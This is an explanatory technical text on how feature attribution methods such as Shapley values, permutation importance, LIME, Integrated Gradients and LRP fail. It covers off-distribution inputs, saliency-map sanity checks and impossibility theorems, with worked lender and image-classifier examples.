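*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". If Shapley values are computed by blacking out pixels, the values for a photograph of a dog will partly reflect how the classifier treats black pixels. Occlusion and LIME would be affected in the same way if they also blacked out pixels.

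### Two features that always match

Suppose a lender takes each applicant's debt from two databases that always match. Call the two columns $a$ and $b$, so that $a = b$ for every applicant, and compare two models:

$$f(a,b) = a + 10(a-b), \qquad g(a,b) = a.$$

The second term of $f$ is zero for every real applicant, so the two models make the same prediction for each of them. For example, both models output 1 for an applicant with $a=b=1$, whom we can compare with a baseline of zeros.

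| Method | Where it evaluates the model | Scores for $f$: $a$, $b$ | Scores for $g$: $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | slopes at (1, 1) | 11, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | slopes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 11, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion | (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 11, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | all four combinations of 0 and 1 | 11, −10 | 1, 0 |

In occlusion, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output of $f$ from 1 to −10, so $a$ scores 11. Setting $b$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 11, so $b$ scores −10. LRP, DeepLIFT, and LIME without its penalty give the same scores because $f$ is linear.

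All of these scores describe the formula for $f$ correctly, and they add up to the output. But they depend on what $f$ does when the databases disagree, which never happens. The second database appears to have lowered the applicant's risk score by 10 points, although no applicant's score would change if the lender switched from $f$ to $g$. (A suppressor variable can also get a negative score, but it helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature. Here $b$ has nothing to cancel.)

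The problem remains even when a method stays close to real inputs. Every point on the Integrated Gradients path has $a=b$ and could be a real applicant. But the slope for $a$ measures how the model's output changes when $a$ changes and $b$ doesn't, which never happens in the data.

The data can't determine these scores. For any number $c$, the model $a + c(a-b)$ fits equally well and gets scores of $1+c$ and $-c$. Because the two features are always equal, each step of ordinary gradient descent changes a linear model's two weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. Weights that start at 10.5 and −10.5 end at 11 and −10, while weights that start at zero end at 0.5 and 0.5. Starting weights are usually much smaller than 10, but any difference between them persists in the same way. Every method in the table then includes that difference in its scores,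 even though the model didn't learn it.

### Shuffled columns in tabular data

Real features are rarely identical, but strongly correlated features can also cause problems. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features whose weights they chose. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. Only features 1 and 2 were correlated. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases per simulation and averaged the results across simulations.

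Without the correlation, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three kinds of model. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks both ranked features 1 and 2 above the three other features with the same weight, and often above feature 9, whose weight was 1.2. An analyst who compared a forest with a network would have found the same wrong order in both. Only the linear models kept the right order. They had an advantage because the true relationship was linear, so a fitted line stayed accurate where there were no data.

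A simpler simulation, in which the outcome depended on feature 1 but not feature 2, shows how the error arises. Shuffling creates cases with a high value of one feature and a low value of the other, and the training data has almost no examples like these. Each tree in a forest predicts the average outcome of the training cases that fall in the same leaf. For the shuffled cases, that leaf may contain cases where both features are high or cases where both are low, depending on how the tree split the data. Changing feature 2 therefore changes the prediction, and the irrelevant feature looks important. With the networks, predictions away from the data instead varied widely from one trained network to the next, which inflated the importance scores.

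Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-feature simulation. They found the same inflation in random forests, but their networks gave features 1 and 2 about the same importance as without the correlation. The error in the networks thus seems to depend on how they are built and trained. They also tested three ways of keeping the altered cases close to the data:

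- Predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, after converting all the features to a normal scale.
- Replace the feature with a "knockoff", a synthetic column that has the same correlations with the other features.
- Move each value only to the edges of a narrow interval around it.

The first two methods came close to the correct values for linear models and networks, and were more variable for forests. The interval method produced two importance measures. One ranked the features wrongly, and the other gave features 1 and 2 the same importance as if they were uncorrelated.

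Restricted shuffling changes what counts as the correct importance, though, because it measures what a feature adds beyond the information in the others. With the correlation of 0.9, the correct importance of features 1 and 2 falls from 0.167 to 0.033, below that of a feature with half their weight. If the goal is to recover the weights, ordinary shuffling ranks the pair too high and restricted shuffling ranks it too low.

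Hooker and Mentch tried four alternatives that involved retraining the model, restricting the new values, or both, and all four gave the pair similarly low ranks. They also proved that for linear models the four methods have nearly the same expected value up to a constant factor, so the agreement is another case of a shared formula. To find out how much the pair matters, they recommend removing or shuffling both features together and retraining.

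The effect can be very large on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston Housing data, and it predicted unseen prices better than their neural network or random forest. Ordinary shuffling ranked the share of land zoned for large lots as the most important feature, with a score of about 220. That score fell to 54 with knockoffs and to 0.72 when they shuffled only the feature's unpredictable part, so the choice of restriction also matters.

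SHAP had the same problem. It gave the property tax rate a value of $448,000 for a home worth $8,800, which the model valued at $6,000. The average home was worth about $22,500, so the other features' scores must have added up to roughly −$465,000. In one of the predictions used to compute these scores, the model valued the home at minus a million dollars. Highway access, which is strongly correlated with the tax rate, received scores as low as about −$400,000 across the dataset. These huge, opposite scores for two correlated features resemble the 11 and −10 of the matched pair.

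The random forest was much less affected. For the neural network, ordinary shuffling still made highway access look about four times as important as restricted shuffling did, although the top features were the same under both methods.

Hooker and Mentch thought that gradients and LIME avoid the problem because they stay close to real cases. The matched pair shows that staying close isn't enough for gradients. LIME, in its usual form for images, doesn't stay close, since it blanks out whole regions.

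### Blacked-out patches in photographs

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how such blanks affect image classifiers. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they removed patches by painting them black. A vision transformer treats each patch as a token, so they could instead leave out the tokens for the removed patches.

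Blacking out parts of a photograph of a flatworm made ResNet-50 label it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Its predictions for other images also shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half of each image was missing. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the image was missing, they were mostly unrelated to what the image showed. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class.

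The effect also appeared in LIME. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the same ResNet-50 predictions with eight different colours for the blanked-out regions. The top regions for any two colours overlapped hardly more than randomly selected regions would. An analyst who uses black for LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion won't see this disagreement, and the results from all three methods will include the network's reaction to black squares.

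The LIME explanations for ViT-S were perfectly consistent, but only because leaving out a token requires no fill colour. Retraining both networks on images with half the patches missing provides better evidence. It made ResNet-50 far more stable but barely changed ViT-S, which suggests ViT-S could already cope with missing tokens.

### Missing words in text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual objection to removing features is too weak. That objection is that the output may fall only because the altered input looks strange. But for a given trained model, removing the features clearly caused the output to change. The important question is where the model's response to the altered input came from.

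Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain the classification of a word, a removal method replaces the word with a mask token and compares the outputs. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for the mask alone, an input that never appeared in the training data. That output depends largely on the model's initial state and training settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but this one partly reflects factors such as the random seed, just as the scores for $a$ and $b$ reflected the starting weights.

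Hase and colleagues also measured how much the method of removing words affects accuracy. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two text datasets, then removed random words in five ways. Accuracy fell least when they used a mask token or hid the words from the attention layers. For BERT on film reviews, replacing word embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing the same words with the mask token.

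Their remedy is to add copies of the training texts with half or more of the words removed to every training batch, so that removing words no longer produces unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. This helps someone who is still building a model, but an auditor usually has to explain an existing model, and retraining it would produce a different one.

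### Deletion tests that repeat the same removal

An analyst who doubts the scores for $f$ might run a faithfulness test by deleting $a$ and $b$ separately. This would check the arithmetic but provide no new evidence about how $f$ treats real applicants, because occlusion computed its scores from the same two deletions. Deleting $a$ lowers the output by 11 and deleting $b$ raises it by 10, as the scores predict. Infidelity, which compares predicted and actual changes, is therefore zero, the best possible value.

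Using another replacement value doesn't help, because the scores correctly predict the effect of any separate change to $a$ or $b$. Testing on realistic inputs doesn't help either. There $a$ and $b$ change together, so the result depends only on the sum of the two scores, and (11, −10), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would all pass.

On real networks, unfamiliar inputs can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked image regions in four ways: with LIME on the network itself, on a copy trained from another seed, and on the other architecture (ResNet-50 or ViT-S), and at random. They then deleted the top regions and counted how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, all four rankings changed about the same number of predictions, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own explanation from a random ranking. For ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed clearly more predictions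 than the other rankings did. The test also worked for ResNet-50 after the network was retrained on incomplete images.

Unfamiliar inputs can also inflate the test scores. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. On yes/no questions, the average comprehensiveness score was 55.8 for ordinary BERT models and 31.6 for models trained on incomplete texts. Part of the gap may be because the models trained on incomplete texts use different words. But Hase and colleagues argue that high scores are easier to reach with ordinary models, since unfamiliar inputs can push their confidence to an extreme.

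Zhang and colleagues could measure the damage directly because their hand-built colour-counting network has a known correct attribution. They ranked attribution methods by how closely each matched it, then compared this ranking with those from three removal tests. Deletion removes the top-scoring pixels first, and insertion adds them first to a blank image. Sensitivity-N checks whether the total score of a random group of pixels tracks the effect of removing that group. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the network's erratic response to unfamiliar colours switched off.

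| Test | Rank correlation with the true ranking, erratic response on | Erratic response off |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

When the erratic response was on, insertion scores were almost unrelated to a method's quality. Even when it was off, no test was fully reliable.

For language models, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) estimated how unusual the altered texts are. It counted a text as off-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. Replacing the top-ranked words with mask or "unknown" tokens made more than 93% of the texts off-distribution for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, but under 2% for a version fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuning also makes a model worse at recognising unusual text,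 so the second figure may be too low.

To avoid strange inputs, the paper trains other language models to rewrite the highlighted words fluently in a way that might flip the prediction. A good attribution method should allow a flip with fewer changes. With the instruction-tuned model, the three rewriting models ranked the attribution methods similarly, while masking, deleting and hiding words gave inconsistent rankings. When the instruction-tuned model classified news stories by topic, no attribution method consistently beat random choice under the new test. The paper acknowledges that fluent rewriting also has a weakness, because the rewriting model may flip the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the model under test.

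Retraining is the other way to keep a test close to the data. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. It takes a lot of computation, and Hase and colleagues note that it can evaluate only large sets of explanations. It also fails on the matched pair. If $g$ is the lender's model and the test deletes $a$, the new model uses $b$ instead and loses no accuracy. ROAR then rates $a$ as unimportant, although $g$ uses only $a$.

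### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

Shapley values can also stay close to the data, depending on how they fill in missing features. The conditional version, which Lundberg and Lee defined for SHAP, draws only values that go with the known ones. The interventional version, the shortcut common in SHAP tools, draws them as if they were unrelated to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

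Here $\bar S$ contains the features not in $S$. Suppose the lender standardises the debt columns so that both average zero. In the conditional version, knowing $a=1$ implies $b=1$, so either feature alone gives the full output of 1. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders.

| Model | Interventional: $a$, $b$ | Conditional: $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
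| $f = a + 10(a-b)$ | 11, −10 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $g = a$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Conditional Shapley values give the same explanation for two models that behave identically on real data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye et al., 2020) argues for using them because they don't depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. The paper proposes computing them either by learning to fill in missing features realistically or by learning the conditional expected output directly.

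In the bottom row, $b$ gets half the credit even though the model $g$ does not use it. This also happens with imperfect correlation. If $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, then at $(1,1)$ the unused feature $b$ scores $\rho/2$. At a correlation of 0.9 that is 0.45, against 0.55 for $a$, the only feature the model uses. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes. If it doesn't, conditional values could still give the postcode a large score because it correlates with missed payments, while interventional values would correctly give it zero.

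Researchers are still divided over this trade-off. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional values as the default for tree models, partly because of work by Janzing and colleagues, who treat the choice as a causal question. Sarpong and Commey also report a theorem from Janzing and colleagues that, for some models with perfectly correlated features, interventional and conditional values can differ by an arbitrary factor. In the family $a + c(a-b)$, for example, the interventional score of $b$ is $-c$, which can be any number, while its conditional score stays at 0.5. Sarpong and Commey cite Kumar and colleagues (2020) for the view that choosing between explanations often means choosing between axioms. Here, the axiom that ignored features score zero conflicts with the axiom that models with the same behaviour on real data get the same scores.

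Whether interventional or conditional scores are better depends on the purpose. If one of the lender's databases might fail, the interventional scores give a useful warning, because an error of one unit in $b$ would shift the output of $f$ by 10 points and leave $g$ unchanged. Conditional scores would not show that risk. But an applicant whose records match gains nothing from learning what $f$ would do if the records differed.

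Conditional values are also harder to compute because they require an estimate of how the features depend on each other. This estimate usually comes from a second model, and every method that relies on that model shares its errors. Methods that stay close to the data also don't always agree. For the matched pair, restricted shuffling gives both features an importance of zero, because each can be predicted perfectly from the other, while conditional Shapley values give them 0.5 each.

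When features always match, the lender can avoid the dispute by treating them as one. Removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the output from 1 to 0 for both $f$ and $g$, so the combined debt feature scores 1 under either version. Partly correlated features are harder to group because their separate effects may matter to the applicant.

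## Maps that barely depend on the model

The attributions for the two matched debt columns revealed little about real applicants, but they described the lender's formula correctly. In contrast, some image attribution methods produce nearly the same map whether or not the network has learned anything, so when two of them agree, the agreement may come from the photograph rather than the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both tests destroy what a network has learned and check for changes in a method's saliency map, which is an attribution drawn as a picture.

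### Randomizing the weights and the labels

The first test works on the network's weights:

1. Compute the map for an image on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

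A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which indicates which layers the map depends on.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorize these labels, so it stays at chance on new images even though it reaches more than 95% accuracy on the training images. If a method explains how a digit's shape leads to its label, its maps for this network should differ from those for a network trained on the correct labels.

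Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also ran both tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's rank correlation between the signed scores
- the same correlation between absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class
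- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images
- the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges

All four measures were close to zero for real maps compared with random noise, so a high value isn't just an effect of the measure.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Randomizing the weights hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same after every weight had been randomized. Shuffling the labels did change the Guided Backpropagation maps of digits, but they still highlighted most of the digit and could have passed for a sensible explanation.

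A software error exaggerated part of this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code kept the maps of both guided methods unchanged when the early layers were randomized. In their own tests, the Guided Backpropagation maps still did not change when the last layer was randomized. That is enough for the method to fail, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

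For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Their SSIM with the original maps and the correlation of absolute values also stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which means the signs no longer matched those in the original maps.

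### Why the image shows through

Both methods multiply a quantity that depends on the network by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, Integrated Gradients gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. (The 2018 paper prints an extra factor of 1/2 here by mistake.) If the weights are random and the baseline is black, the map is a noisy copy of the image.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Take a black-and-white image in which a share $p$ of the pixels is white (1) and the rest are black (0), and multiply it by two independent sets of normally distributed random numbers. The two resulting maps are uncorrelated. Their absolute values, however, have the correlation

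$$\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}(1-p)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}\,p},$$

which is 0.58 when a fifth of the pixels are white. This happens because both maps are zero at every black pixel.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by $x - x'$ from Integrated Gradients. On an Inception network with randomized layers, SSIM fell to almost half its previous value. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

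On a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of text, by contrast, the similarity fell to around zero after randomization, with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that embeddings lack the strong spatial patterns of photographs, and that summing the scores within each token lets positive and negative values cancel. The failure of Integrated Gradients on images therefore doesn't carry over directly to language models.

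The guided methods don't multiply by the input, but their maps still resemble it. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. The detector's output looked strikingly like the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges often outline the object being classified, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on a bird in the image will find the bird's outline convincing.

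A tiny network shows how edges can appear without any training. It slides one $3 \times 3$ filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $w$ is the filter and $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit region, the nine units around a pixel are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge, some are on and others are off, and the score changes. This is true of a random filter as well as a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that deep networks work in a similar way, and the plain gradient did pass their tests on deep networks.

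### Why later layers stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues found that many more methods fail the weight test, and proved why for one group of them. These methods use the $z^+$ rule, a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})}\, R_j.$$

As before, $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. Each layer therefore multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries.

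Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix is always

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column means that the first unit sends 60% of its relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second. All the relevance starts at the first output unit when the method explains class 1, and at the second when it explains class 2.

| Layers passed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Difference in each score |
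|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.444, 0.556 | 0.417, 0.583 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.42996, 0.57004 | 0.42753, 0.57247 | 0.0024 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two maps by 0.3, and both maps approach $(3/7, 4/7)$. After five layers, the maps are too similar to tell which class each one explains. Randomizing the last layer would also barely alter the map, because it would change only the starting relevances.

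The general theorem covers long products of non-negative matrices. Each multiplication replaces the columns with weighted sums of the previous columns, with no negative weights, so the new columns stay within the cone spanned by the previous ones, and the cone narrows. If the matrices approach a limit that has no zero columns and no two columns at right angles, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The layers nearest the output can then only rescale the map, and software usually removes this scaling before displaying the map.

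Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the process gets. They started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and computed the cosine similarity between the results. For most of the methods, it reached at least 0.99 in VGG-16 or ResNet-50, two standard image networks. With the $z^+$ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

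The following methods failed:

- Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and the LRP rule "$\alpha 1 \beta 0$", which all use the $z^+$ rule
- LRP with the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, which also passes on negative contributions but gives them less weight
- PatternAttribution, which weights each connection by an estimate of the signal in the data
- Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and RectGrad, which discard some of the gradient on the way back

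The theorem covers only the first group, and the evidence for the second and third is largely experimental. The last group fails differently because clipping the gradient makes the backward pass nonlinear. Earlier theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found that Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image.

Negative entries can stop the convergence. If the 0.3 in the matrix becomes −0.3, the maps for the two classes are still almost at right angles after five layers, with a cosine of −0.02. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed, because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance turn into each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others. But LRP with $\alpha = 2$ failed, which shows that a few negative contributions may not be enough.

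LRP with the epsilon rule doesn't converge in this way, since it matches gradient times input on ReLU networks. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and SHAP don't have this problem either, because they either use the true gradient or only query the model.

The failing methods barely distinguish between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the $z^+$ map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel". Across 200 images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for the failing methods, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test images contain only one kind of object. They also say it may be harmless where local detail is enough, as in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease.

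Newer methods can have the same weakness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from its own method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reran the layer-by-layer test on a vision transformer, and maps from an LRP rule kept a rank correlation of 0.45 after all the layers were randomized. The paper also found that the paths along which relevance travels through the network changed as soon as the first layer was randomized, so the backward calculation responded to the weights. Most of that information disappeared when the calculation was reduced to one score per pixel, which is all an analyst sees.

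### Objections to the tests

A map can stay the same after the network is randomized even if the method is sensitive to the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of an image with a single digit on an empty background. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network also responds mainly to the digit because there is nothing else in the image, so the two maps can match.

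Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Its maps also differed between the two networks when the task was to detect whether half of a digit was missing. They conclude that the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

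Their evidence is mostly example images, and it doesn't contradict the findings about later layers. They compared trained networks with others whose early layers also differed. Guided Backpropagation can respond to those differences, so it could pass this comparison even if it ignores the last layer.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the way the test ranks methods. One factor in SSIM is

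$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between two patches of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method produces random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to its minimum. Noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

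The other objection is that randomizing a network's top layers changes its output less than one might expect. Strong activations in the untouched lower layers tend to dominate the output, whatever random weights follow. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for a single unit with random weights. Suppose one group of its inputs is at least ten times as strong as another group of equal size. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, add to the effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

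They also found that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a test that replaced the top-ranked regions with blurred copies. This evidence is weaker, because blurring mainly removes edges and so may favour maps that highlight them. Altered images also have the problems described in the previous section. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are imperfect. They advise using randomization only to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank methods by how much the map changes. They cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly showing that Integrated Gradients passes this check if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

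In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods lost some of their advantage, while Guided Backpropagation barely changed. On VGG-16, the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34.

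The second drops the comparison between maps. It measures the complexity $\xi$ of a map by the entropy of its histogram of scores, and calculates the relative increase when the whole network becomes random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}.$$

The reasoning is that a random network has more disordered outputs, so its maps should be more disordered too. Under this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. Hedström and colleagues count all ten methods as passing the yes-or-no test because each changed to some degree, but all scored poorly in absolute terms.

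The new measure also has problems. In some settings it ranked LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below random scores. Its reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across networks and groups of methods, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original test. The ranking of methods by randomization therefore remains unsettled. The result for the $z^+$ rule is more certain because it follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on a similarity measure.

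A method can also pass both tests without being faithful, and Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. An extreme example is a method that uses the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator. It would pass both tests because any change to the weights would give a completely different map, but its maps would explain nothing. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input and LRP pass by comparing the maps for all the classes and setting some pixels to zero. These changes may have improved the maps, but passing the tests doesn't establish that they did.

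### Agreement on an untrained network

The randomization tests compare a method with itself on two networks, but the same idea applies to agreement between methods. Suppose two methods have a rank correlation of 0.7 on a trained network. If neither map changes when the weights are randomized, the correlation is still 0.7, so training can't have produced it. Agreement on an untrained network of the same architecture is therefore the baseline that agreement on the trained network has to exceed.

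Testing each method separately can't replace this comparison. Gradient times input and LRP with the epsilon rule both respond to the weights of a ReLU network, and randomizing the weights scrambles the signs of their attributions. But the two methods share a formula, so the signs scramble in the same way and the methods agree perfectly on any such network. The reference level is therefore 1, and agreement on the trained network can't exceed it.

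For some pairs of methods, training even lowers the agreement. New networks commonly start with all biases at zero. In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient times input. Training then changes the biases, so the two methods' scores can differ. A seemingly high correlation of 0.8 on the trained network would be a drop from 1 before training.

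*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using this kind of control across the whole field, by running every interpretability method on a randomized network as well and testing whether the finding for the trained network stands out. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it hadn't corrected for the large number of comparisons. The 2025 paper applies its test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. The control removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. The paper doesn't measure agreement between attribution methods, but the same reasoning applies to it.

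It also suggests other comparison networks, such as one with a single randomized block or one saved partway through training. A fully random network shows how much agreement comes from the architecture, the input and the methods themselves, while a network with only its last layers randomized shows how much depends on the final decision. Two methods that use the $z^+$ rule could agree more on the trained network than on the fully random one, but no more than on the one with only its last layers randomized.

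The reference level also depends on how the analyst measures agreement. Two maps of independent random scores between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because all the scores are positive. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a practical example from a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map. After complete randomization of the weights, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, but the overlap of the top tenth of image patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. An analyst might conclude from the cosine similarity alone that the map does not depend on the weights, and from the overlap alone that it depends on them completely. A cosine similarity of 0.96 between two methods could likewise mean very little if both produce smooth, positive maps.

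Attribution methods can be correct even when their agreement doesn't exceed the reference level. For example, methods that agree on a linear model agree just as closely when its weights are random, and they describe the model correctly in both cases.

Methods that agree more than they do on an untrained network can still be wrong, because training can create the conditions for a shared failure. A network may learn to saturate, as in the example of the two defaulted loans. Gradients, occlusion and a narrow LIME might then agree much more than they did before training, when the output hadn't yet levelled off.

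## A shared definition of importance

Most attributions describe how a model's output for one input differs from its output for a reference input. They can mislead people who use the scores to answer a different question, even when the methods respond to the model's weights, compute their scores correctly and agree with each other. For example, a rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change, and a doctor wants to know which measurements are signs of a disease.

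### Equal scores and opposite advice

Suppose an applicant who owes two years' income asks whether paying off some of the debt would lower the risk score. The lender's model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Here are two possible contributions from a debt of $d$:

$$h(d) = 2d, \qquad k(d) = \begin{cases} 4d & \text{if } d \le 1.5 \\ 12 - 4d & \text{if } d > 1.5 \end{cases}$$

Both functions equal 0 at $d=0$ and 4 at $d=2$, so with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values all give debt 4 points, whichever function the model uses. But if the applicant pays off debt equal to a quarter of a year's income, the risk score falls by 0.5 under $h$ and rises by 1 under $k$, so the applicant can't tell from the four matching attributions whether to make that payment.

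*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem is general. The theorem covers methods that are linear and satisfy completeness (with many baselines, relative to the model's average output over them). Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

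Integrated Gradients and the interventional form of SHAP also give zero to any feature that a model ignores. For a model that adds up separate functions $h_j(x_j)$, this leaves only one possible score:

$$\phi_j = h_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[h_j(X'_j)\big],$$

where $X'$ is a baseline drawn from the reference data. The score depends on only two facts about $h_j$, its value at the input and its average over the baselines. A function that can bend often enough can match both numbers and still rise, fall or stay flat near the input. The theorem therefore needs a model class rich enough to contain such functions, and neural networks easily meet that condition.

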